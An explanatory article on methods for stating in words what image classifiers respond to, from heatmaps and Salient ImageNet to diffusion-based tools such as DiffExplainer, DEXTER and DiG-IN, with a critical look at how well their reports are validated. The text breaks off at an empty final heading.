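# Natural-language explanation of what image classifiers respond to

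## What does it mean to say in words what an image classifier responds to?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list along with a score. Natural-language explanation of image classifiers is the branch of interpretability research that tries to state in ordinary sentences which visual patterns raise that score. Such explanations are useful partly because a classifier can return the right label because of the wrong pattern, and someone who has never looked inside a network can still read a sentence about the pattern, doubt it and check it.

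A photograph that a classifier labels "dog sled" with high confidence may show a sled, a team of dogs, a driver and a lot of snow, any of which could have produced the score. Someone who plans to use the classifier on sleds parked in a barn, or on dogs running loose in winter, needs to know which, but can't tell from the label or the score. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for one classifier, none of the five most important features for "dog sled" includes a sled.

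"Dog sled" is one of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers have used to train and compare a large share of the classifiers in this literature. The ImageNet training set has 1.28 million pictures, roughly 1,300 per class. Each picture is labeled with a class name, but not with where the object is or which parts of the scene belong to it. Training therefore rewards any pattern that helps predict the name, including the snow around a dog sled.

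### From pixels to a score

Many layers first turn the pixels into a list of numbers, the features. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the list has 2,048 entries. Each entry rises when some pattern is present in the picture, but nobody chose or named the patterns. The final layer has one weight for each feature and class. To score "dog sled", the layer multiplies each feature by its weight for that class and adds up the products. The sum is the class's raw score, or logit. The class with the highest logit becomes the label, and a last step rescales all the logits into scores that add up to one.

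Suppose one feature rises with snow and another rises with dogs. For our photograph, the snow feature has a value of 3 and a weight of 0.5 towards "dog sled", so it adds 1.5 to that logit. The dog feature has a value of 2 and a weight of 0.4, so it adds 0.8, but the user sees only the total.

A unit is any single component of the network whose output one can measure: a neuron, a channel (the grid of values that one filter produces as it passes over the image), or a class output such as "dog sled". Explaining a unit means finding out what makes its output increase. For the last layer, part of this is arithmetic. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) defines a feature's importance for a class as its average activation, over the images that the network assigns to the class, times its weight towards that class. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) describes the same product as the feature's average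 contribution to the logit. This calculation can identify feature 1,207, say, as important for "dog sled", but it cannot provide a description of the feature, such as "snow".

### What a heatmap leaves open

The most common way to look further is a heatmap, which colours the regions of a picture that most activated a unit or contributed most to a class score. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input matter more to the decision than others, which one can test by erasing those parts. If the heatmap colours the snow in the dog sled picture but not the sled, the user has evidence that the snow mattered more to the classifier's decision.

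A heatmap shows which region of an image a classifier responds to, but not always what it responds to within that region. In one of Singla and Feizi's examples, the heatmap is enough, because the red area covers the ground and leaves out the water and the sky. In another, the red area covers both a cougar and some wires, so the heatmap alone doesn't show which of them matters. To find out, they used optimisation to alter the image so that the feature's value increased, which exaggerated the wires and left the cougar unchanged.

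Even when a heatmap marks a single object, it doesn't show whether the classifier responded to colour, texture or shape. *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2025) gives the example of a leatherback turtle that a classifier labelled "volcano". Three heatmap methods mark the main object, which does little to explain what about a turtle could look like a volcano. The paper's own method, which needs no human-written explanations, produced a sentence about a bright red glow. Similarly, in an example from *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), a system answers "Is it cloudy?" and points to patches of sky, which anyone would have to look at whether the answer was yes or no. But a heatmap can also be more informative than words, as when the same system was asked whether a man on a surfboard was leaning forward and wrote that he was riding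 a wave.

Some patterns have no specific location in an image. Singla and Feizi concede that their approach, which relies on heatmaps and exaggerated images, might miss these, such as signals of a person's gender or race.

### What the sentence claims

"The classifier responds to snow" can be a local or a global explanation. A local explanation covers one prediction on one image, such as that the classifier labelled this photograph "dog sled" because of the snow behind the dogs. A global explanation describes what the "dog sled" output responds to across all images. Heatmaps are local, so getting a global statement from them requires looking at many and generalising. A global statement that holds in general can still be wrong for a particular image.

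Either version can sound right and be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. "This is a dog sled because dogs in harness are pulling a sled" is plausible and may be true of the photograph, but it is unfaithful if the logit came from snow and fir trees. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu under which a sound argument for the correct answer is independent of how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot certify faithfulness by judging the quality of explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also think it is a mistake to treat faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so it is more useful to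 ask how faithful it is and for which inputs.

Evidence that an explanation is faithful can be correlational or causal. For example, a classifier's "dog sled" logit may be high on snowy pictures. This correlation is weak evidence that the classifier responds to snow, because most photographs of sleds contain snow, and a classifier that ignored snow would show the same pattern. Causal evidence requires changing the snow, leaving the rest of the picture alone, and checking whether the logit changes.

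Singla and Feizi call a feature core for a class if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it tends to appear with the object but isn't part of it, such as the fingers in pictures of a band aid. The same feature can be core for one class and spurious for another. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) found a feature, probably "mountain", that is spurious for Alpine ibex, ski and marmot but core for valley and volcano. Spurious features can still be useful. A flame is not part of a matchstick, but it is decent evidence that one is there, especially when the glare hides the stick.

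### Salient ImageNet

Salient ImageNet is the closest thing this field has to a set of correct answers. Singla and Feizi built it from a ResNet-50 that was adversarially trained, meaning trained on pictures with small alterations chosen to mislead it. Earlier work had found that the features of such networks often match patterns people can recognise. Singla and Feizi took the five most important features for each of 232 classes. For each feature, they showed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk the five pictures that activated it most, with heatmaps, versions that exaggerated the pattern, and a description of the class. Five workers judged whether the pattern belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, 160 of the 1,160 pairs of class and feature were spurious.

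Singla, Moayeri and Feizi extended the work to all 1,000 classes, with 4,370 class-feature pairs labeled core and 630 labeled spurious. At least one of the five features labeled for each class was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were spurious in 15. Workers also checked whether each feature's heatmaps kept to the same pattern over a larger set of images. They agreed that the heatmaps did for 96% of the core pairs and 87% of the spurious ones, so the spurious labels are less reliable. The labels cover only five of 2,048 features for each class, in one network. Singla and Feizi found more spurious features at the fourth and fifth ranks than at higher ranks, which suggests that there are others further down.

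Researchers can test any classifier by altering the marked regions. Singla and Feizi added random noise to a region and measured how far accuracy fell. They preferred noise to blacking the region out because ordinary classifiers haven't been trained on images with black patches, so a drop in accuracy might reflect the unfamiliar image rather than the loss of the pattern. For the class "drake", a standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell by at least 41.5 percentage points when noise was added to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, but by at most 4.6 points when noise was added to a core region, such as the bird's head.

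This is causal evidence, and far stronger than a heatmap. Singla and colleagues reason that if a model does not use a region, adding noise there should change nothing. However, the masks are soft and can spill over, and the later paper shows a background mask that also covers much of the object. Noise also spoils colour, texture and outline together, so the drop shows that the watery region matters, but not whether "water", "ripples" or "blue" is the right word for it.

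### Text trained on human reasons

For years, the main way to describe regions in words was to collect sentences in which people give reasons and train a text generator to write similar ones.

In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) worked with photographs of 200 bird species. Their generator received a bird classifier's features and the predicted species, and wrote sentences of the form "This is a western grebe because this bird has a long white neck". The sentences it was trained on had been written to describe birds, not to give reasons for a classification. Training also rewarded sentences from which a second program could guess the species. Hendricks and colleagues distinguished introspection, which explains how a network arrives at its output, from justification, which explains how the visible evidence fits the output. They chose justification because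 they thought it more useful to non-experts.

Their own comparisons show that such text can depend only loosely on the picture. One version received only the species name, so it wrote the same sentence for every bird of a species. It still scored slightly higher for agreement with human descriptions than a version that received only the image (27.9 against 27.7 on METEOR, a measure of word overlap). The full system scored higher than both, at 29.2. When the researchers gave it a cliff swallow labelled "painted bunting", a very colourful species, it described colours the swallow does not have.

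Park and colleagues collected written reasons for classifications. For pictures of people doing things, annotators completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because..", with the correct action already filled in. They also collected reasons for visual question answering, in which a system answers a question about a picture. The resulting model also justified its wrong answers. When it misclassified an activity as vacuuming, it pointed to a vacuum-like object and wrote a reason to match.

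The problem is that the generator is trained to match sentences written by people who saw the picture and the correct answer but knew nothing of the classifier. Two classifiers might both label our photograph "dog sled", one because of the sled and the other because of the snow. The human sentence is the same for both, so training does not reward the generator for telling them apart, even if the features it receives reflect the difference. Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) write in *Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language* that their text "is not meant to reflect the internal reasoning process of the neural network".

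Written explanations can help people judge whether a system was right. Park and colleagues showed people a picture, the correct answer and the system's explanation, and asked whether the system had got it right. For activities, their accuracy rose from 51.5% without an explanation to 80.5% with one. That is a useful result, but much of the gain probably comes from the text depending on the predicted answer. If the explanation mentions vacuuming and the correct answer is something else, people can tell that the system was wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that people can perform better with an explanation unrelated to how the model decided, as long as its appearance varies with whether the model is right.

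Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022), in *NLX-GPT*, objected that a separate explainer is independent of the model that gives the answer. They tried to close this gap by building a single model that writes the answer and the reason in one stream of text, and they called the result faithful. Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, gave greyscale pictures to this model and others, including the one by Park and colleagues. Asked what season it was, NLX-GPT answered "fall" because "the trees are green and the grass is dry". This implies that the model found green in the picture, which is impossible in greyscale. It may have inferred the colour from the presence of trees.

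The explanations also misled readers. Of 160 participants, half saw answers alone and half saw answers with reasons. All saw the pictures in colour and did not know about the manipulation. When NLX-GPT gave wrong answers from greyscale input to questions about everyday photographs, participants rated its ability to recognise colours on a five-point scale, with an average of 1.73 without explanations and 2.36 with them. These are question-answering systems, not plain classifiers, but they are trained in the same way. By 2025 Sammani and Deligiannis, two of the three researchers behind NLX-GPT, had accepted the objection, writing that explanations learned in this way reflect what the annotators wanted.

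### CLIP, diffusion models and vision-language models

Most later methods drop the human-written reasons and rely on three general-purpose tools, each of which comes with habits of its own.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits a picture. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for texts, and each turns its input into a list of numbers that represents a point in a shared space. The training data were 400 million pictures from the internet with their accompanying text. In each batch, training moved the true pairs closer together and all the mismatched combinations further apart. To classify a photograph, one encodes the class names as text and picks the one nearest to the photograph. CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet this way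 without using any of ImageNet's training pictures. Researchers also use CLIP to find the word closest to an image or the images closest to a word. Its measurements are not neutral, however. Of the 42 models that Singla, Moayeri and Feizi tested, versions of CLIP built on the transformer architecture relied least on the object relative to its surroundings.

A diffusion model learns to make pictures by training on photographs with random noise added and predicting the noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a picture emerges. A text prompt can guide each step. In Stable Diffusion, which Carnemolla and colleagues use, CLIP's text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that guide the model. Researchers can therefore generate hundreds of pictures of "a dog on snow" and feed them to a classifier. But the prompt determines only part of each picture.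 The model fills in the rest with whatever tended to go with those words in its training data, so the classifier may be responding to something the prompt didn't mention.

A vision-language model takes pictures and text and answers in text. NLX-GPT is a small, early example of the basic design. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into numbers, and a language model, here a reduced version of GPT-2, writes one word at a time based on the picture and the words so far. Training raises the probability of the words that people wrote. Today's chat assistants that accept photographs are far larger, have had much broader training, and describe most pictures well. However, a model can choose a word because it is likely given the text, without using the image. Sammani and colleagues give the example of models that answer "yellow" whenever they are asked about the colour of a banana, even when the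 banana in the picture is ripe and black.

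## How can images be generated that show what a class output prefers?

To see what raises a class output, such as the "dog sled" logit, researchers can start from an arbitrary image and alter it until the output is as high as possible. This is called activation maximisation. They could instead run many photographs through the classifier and look at those with the highest logits, but most of those will show a sled, dogs and snow together, which makes it hard to tell which of them raises the logit. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, point out two further problems with such a search: it needs photographs like those in the training data, which an outsider may not have, and the most informative picture may not be among them.

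### Climbing the score

Activation maximisation dates back to a 2009 technical report by Dumitru Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal. It adjusts the picture while holding the network's weights fixed, the reverse of training.

Let f(x) be the output of the chosen unit for an image x. The goal is the x for which f(x) is largest. Backpropagation, the calculation that also drives training, gives the gradient: how much f(x) would rise if each pixel value increased slightly. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes one step of the search as

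x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x

where η sets the size of the step. Repeating the step moves the picture uphill until f(x) stops rising. That point is only a local maximum, meaning that no small change would raise the output further, and a different starting image may lead to a different one. So a generated picture shows something that the class output responds to strongly. It may not be what the output responds to most, and it is rarely everything.

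Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to an ImageNet classifier. They searched for the image I that maximises

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S(I) is the logit of the class, ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets how heavily extreme values count against the image. They used the logit and not the probability, because a search can raise a class's probability merely by pushing down the logits of other classes. They tried the probability too, and the images came out less distinct.

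### Why the first images looked like noise

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, consists of about 150,000 numbers, and nearly every way of setting them looks like static. A gradient step can change each number imperceptibly, and the small effects add up to a large change in the logit. Nguyen and colleagues call the results of an unconstrained search "fooling" images, which excite a neuron without resembling anything it learned to detect. *Probing the Probes* (2025) likens their fine-grained patterns to those in adversarial examples, the slightly altered pictures that mislead a classifier. According to *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), much of the noise arises as the gradient passes back through the many convolutional blocks of a deep network. Images made for the early layers of a diffusion model, where this path is short, were clear without special measures.

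A noisy image is faithful only in that the classifier gives it a high score. It reveals little about how the classifier treats photographs, and nobody can describe it in words. Researchers therefore added constraints by hand. They blurred the image between steps, penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, or shifted the image at random. Random shifts help because a pattern that works only in one exact position loses its effect when the image moves, while coarser patterns still work.

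Nguyen and colleagues replaced these rules with a learned constraint. They used a generator network G, which turns a list of numbers, the code y, into a picture. G had been trained to rebuild photographs from the features a classifier computes from them. Keeping both networks fixed, they adjusted the code rather than the pixels to maximise f(G(y)) − λ‖y‖, and kept each number in the code within a range based on real photographs. This limited the search to pictures the generator could produce, which looked almost real.

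The realism of images made with a learned generator is not evidence about the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best images, and found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it activated the neuron. They argue that if an image made for the "lawn mower" neuron contains grass, we can be more confident that the neuron responds to grass. I'd be wary of that inference because the generator learned from photographs in which lawn mowers stand on grass, so it may add grass whether or not the neuron responds to it.

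Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, put the tension between natural images and strong responses into one formula. Suppose p(x) is how probable an image is among natural images and s(x) is the unit's activation. Among all collections of images with the same average activation, the one that departs least from natural images gives each image a probability proportional to

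p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

When β is zero, the collection consists of ordinary photographs. As β grows, the unit's activation counts for more relative to how typical the image is. Searching for the single image that activates the unit most is the extreme case, so it tends to produce an image unlike any real photograph.

### Steering a diffusion model without words

*Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) argues that a generator network can hide what a classifier has learned. For the class "bee" in CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the method of Nguyen and colleagues generated bees, while DiffExplainer, which uses a diffusion model, generated flowers. DiffExplainer also generated the US flag for "flagpole" and dogs, snow and trees for "dog sled".

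A diffusion model receives its prompt as a series of vectors, one for each word or part of a word. DiffExplainer replaces a word with a soft prompt, a vector that can take any values. At each step, the diffusion model generates a picture from the prompt, the classifier scores it, and the gradient passes back through both models to adjust the vector. Each step starts from new random noise because a vector tuned to one starting point would work for only one picture. A fast version of the diffusion model, which needs fewer than ten denoising steps, keeps the computation manageable. Researchers can also put fixed words before the vector, such as "A texture of" or "A shape of", to examine one aspect of the class.

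A picture of flowers that the classifier labels "bee" proves that the classifier can output that label without a bee in the image. Bees may still contribute to the output, and flowers may not determine the label when a bee is present. The trees in the "dog sled" picture may raise the logit, or the diffusion model may just tend to add trees to such scenes.

Pennisi and colleagues also used the method to sort features into core and spurious automatically. They generated ten images per feature and used a segmentation model to measure how much of each image showed the named object. For animate classes whose five labelled features were all core or all spurious, the results agreed with the human labels in Salient ImageNet more than 80% of the time. For classes with both kinds, agreement fell to about 50%, roughly what guessing between two labels would give. They attribute the drop to the human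 labels, which is possible, but the mixed classes are also the hardest to sort.

The soft prompt need not correspond to any word, which is a drawback for an explanation in words. Pennisi and colleagues tried a variant that had to choose from the vocabulary, and for "bee" it produced "a picture of flower cluster". They presented this variant as a first step. They also reported that the main method sometimes got stuck and produced unclear images, depending on the random seed.

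### How DEXTER chooses its words

DEXTER, the system by Carnemolla and colleagues, keeps the loop of drawing, scoring and correcting, but builds the prompt from real words. BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks, fills the six in the template "a picture of a … with … and … and … and … and …".

On its own, BERT would fill the blanks with whatever is likely in ordinary text. DEXTER places one extra vector of 768 numbers in front of the sentence, and changing this vector changes how BERT fills the blanks. The search adjusts only this vector, while BERT, CLIP, the diffusion model and the classifier stay fixed.

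For each blank, BERT scores all 30,522 entries in its vocabulary. Simply taking the highest-scoring entry would block the gradient, because a slight change to the vector usually doesn't change which word scores highest. DEXTER instead uses Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores and then picks the highest, so the prompt contains a definite word. When calculating the gradient, it treats the choice as if it had been a smooth mixture of words. The noise also makes the search try different words.

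The diffusion model encodes its prompts with CLIP, whose vocabulary of 49,408 entries only partly overlaps with BERT's. A matrix translates between the two, with a row for each BERT entry and a column for each CLIP entry. A single 1 in a row marks the matching CLIP entry. If a BERT entry has no match, its row is all zeros, and choosing that word produces a meaningless input. The search learns to avoid such words, so they can't appear in an explanation even if they would fit.

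CLIP then encodes the prompt, Stable Diffusion generates an image in four denoising steps, and the classifier scores it. The gradient runs back through all these steps to the 768 numbers. DEXTER needs access to the classifier's weights but no photographs.

For a class output, the loss is −log n, where n is the probability of the class. Simonyan and colleagues avoided this quantity. A prompt can lower the loss by leaving out whatever would raise another class's score, so its words may describe what separates "dog sled" from the other 999 classes as much as what raises the "dog sled" logit.

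In early experiments the gradient that reached the vector was too small, and the search slowed down or failed to settle. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore added a shorter route. For each blank i, DEXTER remembers a promising word, the pseudo-label yᵢ, and the loss Lᵢ that goes with it. Lᵢ starts at infinity, so the first word tried becomes the first pseudo-label. An additional term then rewards BERT for giving the remembered word a high probability. Its gradient passes only through BERT. The full loss is

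L = Σₖ ℓ(nₖ) − Σᵢ log s(i, yᵢ)

The first sum is over the target units, where ℓ(n) = −log n for a class output and ℓ(n) = −n for a feature inside the network. The second sum is over the blanks, where s(i, yᵢ) is the probability BERT assigns to the pseudo-label in blank i.

A poor word can occasionally produce a picture with a low loss by chance. DEXTER therefore records the losses each word has produced in each blank, and replaces the pseudo-label only if the new word's average loss is below Lᵢ. Suppose Lᵢ is 1.0, and a word that has already produced losses of 2.0 and 2.4 now produces 0.4. The new loss is below 1.0, but the average is 1.6, so the pseudo-label stays. As written, the rule can still accept a poor word the first time it appears, because its average is then just one loss, which may be low by chance.

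When the target is a single class output, all six blanks also share the same loss, because there is only one picture to score. A word may therefore become a pseudo-label because of the other words in the sentence. The finished prompt has passed a test only as a whole, not word by word.

### Do the words raise the score?

Carnemolla and colleagues tested the prompts on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 behind Salient ImageNet. They used the 15 classes whose five labelled features are all spurious and 15 randomly chosen classes whose five labelled features are all core. For each class, they generated 100 images from the finished prompt and counted how many the classifier labelled as the target class. The table shows the average percentages, with the standard deviation across classes.

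| Prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 43.06 ± 38.86 | 86.40 ± 23.83 | 64.73 |
| ChatGPT description | 41.20 ± 40.78 | 78.53 ± 34.02 | 59.87 |
| DiffExplainer captions | 33.20 ± 41.07 | 47.66 ± 44.80 | 39.83 |
| DEXTER | 63.00 ± 31.20 | 87.86 ± 15.14 | 75.43 |

DEXTER's advantage over prompting with the class name alone comes almost entirely from the spurious classes, where it gains 20 points, compared with less than 1.5 in the core classes. One reason is that the class name already scored 100 in eight of the 15 core classes, including "lion" and "cello". The pattern also makes sense if the classifier relies on surroundings. A prompt that names only the object leaves the surroundings to the diffusion model, while DEXTER can specify surroundings that the classifier responds to.

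However, scores vary widely. With the class name alone, "patio" scored 100, "snorkel" 41 and "balance beam" 0. Drawing new sets of images changes a class's score by only a few points, so most of the variation is between classes. With 15 classes in each group, a 20-point difference in averages is suggestive but could be due to chance, and Carnemolla and colleagues give no significance test for it.

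The low score for DiffExplainer also needs careful interpretation, because that row tests captions rather than the soft prompts themselves, and a caption probably loses some of the information in a soft prompt. A high score doesn't guarantee a good explanation either, since "A picture of a tiger" scores 100 without mentioning stripes, colour or jungle.

The pseudo-label term is essential. Adding it raised the average from 11.83 to 75.43 for prompts with six blanks, and from 23.73 to 43.93 for prompts with one. Six blanks did worse than one without the term because extra words help only if the search can find good ones. Adding more adjustable vectors lowered the average on eight classes, from 87.75 with one vector to 44.50 with ten.

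### Dogs and snow, but no sled

The finding that none of the five most important features for "dog sled" includes a sled comes from a different use of DEXTER. Carnemolla and colleagues targeted those features one at a time, using prompts with a single blank. The resulting pictures matched the regions that Salient ImageNet's heatmaps mark. The workers who labelled Salient ImageNet had already judged all five features spurious.

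Pennisi and colleagues had found dogs, snow and trees for the same class in CaffeNet, a quite different network. Both classifiers respond to what usually surrounds a sled, which suggests that the cause is the ImageNet photographs they share. But a lower-ranked feature may well respond to sleds, so the finding supports "this classifier can recognise the class from its surroundings" better than "this classifier ignores sleds". The score of 98 for "a picture of a dogsled" doesn't show which claim is right, because such a picture probably contains dogs and snow too.

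To test whether people find such images informative, Carnemolla and colleagues recruited 100 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker saw 15 images generated by DEXTER or DiffExplainer, each next to a photograph with a heatmap, and chose what the image shared with the highlighted region: shape, colour, texture, material, meaning, context, several of these, or nothing. Workers chose meaning and context more often for DEXTER, and shape, colour and texture more often for DiffExplainer. They also answered "nothing" less often for DEXTER. The overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.032).

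The study measures whether people see a resemblance to a heatmap, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. DEXTER's images also came from its one-blank version, which was the weaker one in the prompt comparison. Still, one would expect this trade-off from the two designs, because a soft prompt can represent a curve or a shade that has no name, while DEXTER is limited to words, and most words that produce good images name things.

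### What a prompt made of words can miss

DEXTER loses little if the classifier responds to snow, because "snow" is a word and the diffusion model can draw it. If the classifier responds to a particular curve, DEXTER may return an object that happens to have the curve. The language model that writes DEXTER's report then receives only pictures of that object, so the reader gets a clear description of the object instead of the curve. DiffExplainer might show the curve itself, but someone would still have to recognise and name it. DEXTER's preference for concepts is its main advantage for explanations in words, because concepts are easy to describe, but it can cause errors when the classifier is responding to something like a texture.

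*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026), a successor to DEXTER from the same group, works without gradients and uses only the classifier's output probabilities. After each picture, language models rewrite the prompt based on whether the probability of the class rose or fell. The system then takes the meaningful words from the better prompts and scores each one separately, a check that DEXTER's shared loss does not provide. For the "snorkel" class in a ResNet-50, it found water, waves and marine animals.

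The method failed on "howler monkey", whose photographs often show dense foliage with subtle textures and shapes. Changing the wording barely affected the probability, so the search had no clear direction. On the same 30 classes as DEXTER, UNBOX's words for a ResNet-50 were closer to the class names, with a similarity of 0.64 against DEXTER's 0.47. Closer words aren't necessarily better explanations. If a classifier recognizes "dog sled" by the snow, "snow" is the correct explanation, even though "sled" is closer to the class name. *UNBOX* acknowledges that a low similarity may reflect a real bias in the classifier.

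Zhou and colleagues argue that any prompt, even a soft prompt, can produce only some of the images a diffusion model could make. Those images may be enough for class outputs but not for features inside a network, many of which have no simple name. Their alternative, EnergyDPS, uses no prompt. At each denoising step, it estimates the finished image and adjusts the current one to raise the unit's activation.

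They compared the methods on 100 features of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network, after adjusting them to reach similar activations. Four people rated how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared concept, from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92 and DiffExplainer 1.95. The study is small, and clear images don't necessarily show accurately what a feature responds to, but the result suggests that it is better to generate the image first and put it into words afterward.

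### Images on which two classifiers disagree

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2024) also searches beyond prompts written in words. It runs Stable Diffusion so that the starting noise and the encoded prompt completely determine the image, and adjusts both, using a separate encoding for each denoising step. One experiment generated images for four neurons in an ImageNet classifier that all respond to water. Each neuron's average activation was between 12.66 and 18.21 on its own images and at most 2.67 on those made for the others. Describing all four neurons with the word "water" would be correct but would miss how they differ.

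The more unusual application compares two classifiers, f and g. Starting from "a photograph of a" and the class name, DiG-IN alters the image x to maximise

P_f(class | x) − P_g(class | x)

This produces an image that f confidently assigns to the class but g does not. Typical examples of the class are excluded because both classifiers recognise them.

Augustin and colleagues first compared an adversarially trained classifier with a standard one of the same design. The objects in the generated images kept their shapes but acquired smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. For one picture of a cabbage, the standard classifier's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.00, while the adversarially trained classifier's rose from 0.57 to 0.82. This fits earlier findings that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape.

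They then compared CLIP, used as a classifier, with ConvNeXt, a network trained on ImageNet labels. CLIP labelled waffles as "waffle iron" and a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". For "space bar", the search produced an image of the words "space bar" in front of a starry background. Because CLIP compares the picture with the class names, an image that matches only part of a name can apparently be enough for CLIP to choose that class.

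Augustin and colleagues checked these errors on real photographs from a large internet collection. For a photograph of a waffle, CLIP gave "waffle iron" a confidence of 1.00 and ConvNeXt gave it 0.18. The two models disagreed in the same way on photographs of spoons on wooden tables. These photographs are better evidence than generated pictures alone, because they show that the error occurs without the diffusion model.

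Comparing two classifiers on the same picture also helps separate their preferences from the diffusion model's. Both classifiers receive any features the diffusion model tends to add, so the picture can't alone explain a difference in their scores. However, the method can miss what the classifiers have in common. If both use snow to recognize a dog sled, adding or removing snow changes both scores, so a search for differences won't necessarily reveal that they rely on it.

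## How does a language model turn those images into a report, and is the report right?

DEXTER draws one picture at each step of its search for a prompt, for up to 5,000 steps. To explain a class, Carnemolla and colleagues collect 50 pictures that the classifier assigns to that class. GPT-4o mini, a small vision-language model from OpenAI, describes each picture in one sentence. In a second call, the same model receives the class name and the 50 sentences, but not the pictures, and writes a report on what the classifier responds to.

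DEXTER's search for words can miss textures, and the captions may lose them too. For example, the caption "huskies pulling a sled through a snowy forest" leaves out that the snow was grainy. The language model writing the report also receives no captions of pictures that the classifier rejected. If all 50 accepted pictures show trees, that is informative only if the rejected pictures show trees less often.

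### What the instructions steer

The captioner's instructions are to write a short sentence with all the key attributes, including ethnicity and age if the subject is a person. Most captions of faces will therefore mention something like skin tone, whatever the classifier responds to, and a writer who reads about skin tone 50 times may well treat it as a finding. The instructions don't mention gender, but captions usually reveal it through words like "man" and "woman".

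The language model is told how the images were produced and asked which attributes the classifier uses. Its report must include a hypothesis about bias and end by judging, with reasons, whether the classifier is biased. The instructions don't define bias or allow the language model to answer that the captions contain too little information to decide. It therefore gives a verdict even when the captions contain no evidence either way.

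Carnemolla and colleagues also compared verdicts across four ImageNet classifiers. For all four, the verdict was "not biased" for "lion" and "biased" for "baseball player", which they take as a sign that the ImageNet photographs are the cause. That is plausible, but the four analyses also share a diffusion model, a captioner and a set of instructions, any of which could produce the same verdict four times. The "jeep" result is better evidence that the verdict depends on the classifier, because it was "biased" for a standard ResNet-50 and "not biased" for an adversarially trained one, with the rest of the pipeline the same. However, two single reports can also differ by chance.

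### A bias planted on purpose

Nobody knows what a correct report on an ImageNet class would say, so Carnemolla and colleagues ran a test with a known bias in the training data. They trained two small classifiers to separate people aged 20–29 from people aged 50–59, using FairFace, a collection of about 100,000 photographs of faces. One classifier was trained on equal numbers of men and women in both age groups, while the other was trained on more men than women in the younger group and more women than men in the older group. The second classifier could therefore use gender as a shortcut for predicting age, and if it did, a faithful report should mention gender.

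DEXTER produced four reports, one for each class of each classifier. The 100 Mechanical Turk workers who had compared pictures with heatmaps also rated these reports from 1 to 5. GPT-4, an older and larger OpenAI model, gave an overall rating on the same scale and a separate one for factual consistency. Carnemolla and colleagues also ran the captioner and the writer on the actual training images and measured how similar the resulting reports were to DEXTER's.

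| Report | People | GPT-4, overall | GPT-4, consistency | Similarity to report from training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29, too many men | 4.20 | 4.29 | 4.58 | 0.92 |
| 20–29, balanced | 3.89 | 4.80 | 4.80 | 0.85 |
| 50–59, too many women | 4.10 | 4.63 | 3.66 | 0.91 |
| 50–59, balanced | 3.88 | 4.19 | 3.68 | 0.91 |
| Average | 4.01 | 4.48 | 4.19 | 0.90 |

These are good marks. I don't think they show much about whether the reports are right.

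### What the ratings measure

The workers knew the answer before they read the reports. For the 20–29 class of the unbalanced classifier, they were told that the training data overrepresented men and asked whether the report accurately identified this bias. For the balanced classifier, they were told that equal representation had removed the bias and asked whether the report identified its absence. Someone has to know the truth to mark accuracy, but a reader who is already looking for a gender bias can find it in a passing remark and overlook everything else. A stricter test would be to hide the answer, have people judge from the report alone which gender, if any, the training data overrepresented, and count the correct guesses.

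GPT-4 rated the reports using the same instructions as the human raters, and it also saw neither the classifier nor the pictures. Carnemolla and colleagues report that its ratings were statistically equivalent to the human ones, meaning that the averages differ by less than 0.5. The actual difference is 0.47. For the balanced 20–29 report the difference is 0.91, and GPT-4 rated that report highest of the four, while the human raters placed it third. Even close agreement would have shown only that people and GPT-4 interpret the text in the same way.

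The similarity scores are weaker evidence than they seem, even though the training images really do contain the planted imbalance. Each score comes from a model that turns the two texts into lists of numbers and compares the lists. The same writer produced both reports in each pair from the same instructions, about the same class and under the same headings, so the two texts will be similar even if they disagree about gender.

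The obvious control is to compare DEXTER's report on the unbalanced classifier with the training-image report for the balanced one. If that mismatched pair also scored 0.9, the matched score would be no evidence that DEXTER's report is right. Carnemolla and colleagues don't give this comparison, so we can't tell whether 0.85 to 0.92 is high. The training-image report is also an imperfect standard, because it describes the images, and the classifier may have learned only some of what they contain.

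They did run one check that involves a classifier directly. They added phrases from reports to image prompts and measured the response, but they ran this check on ImageNet classes, not on these four reports.

### What the reports contain

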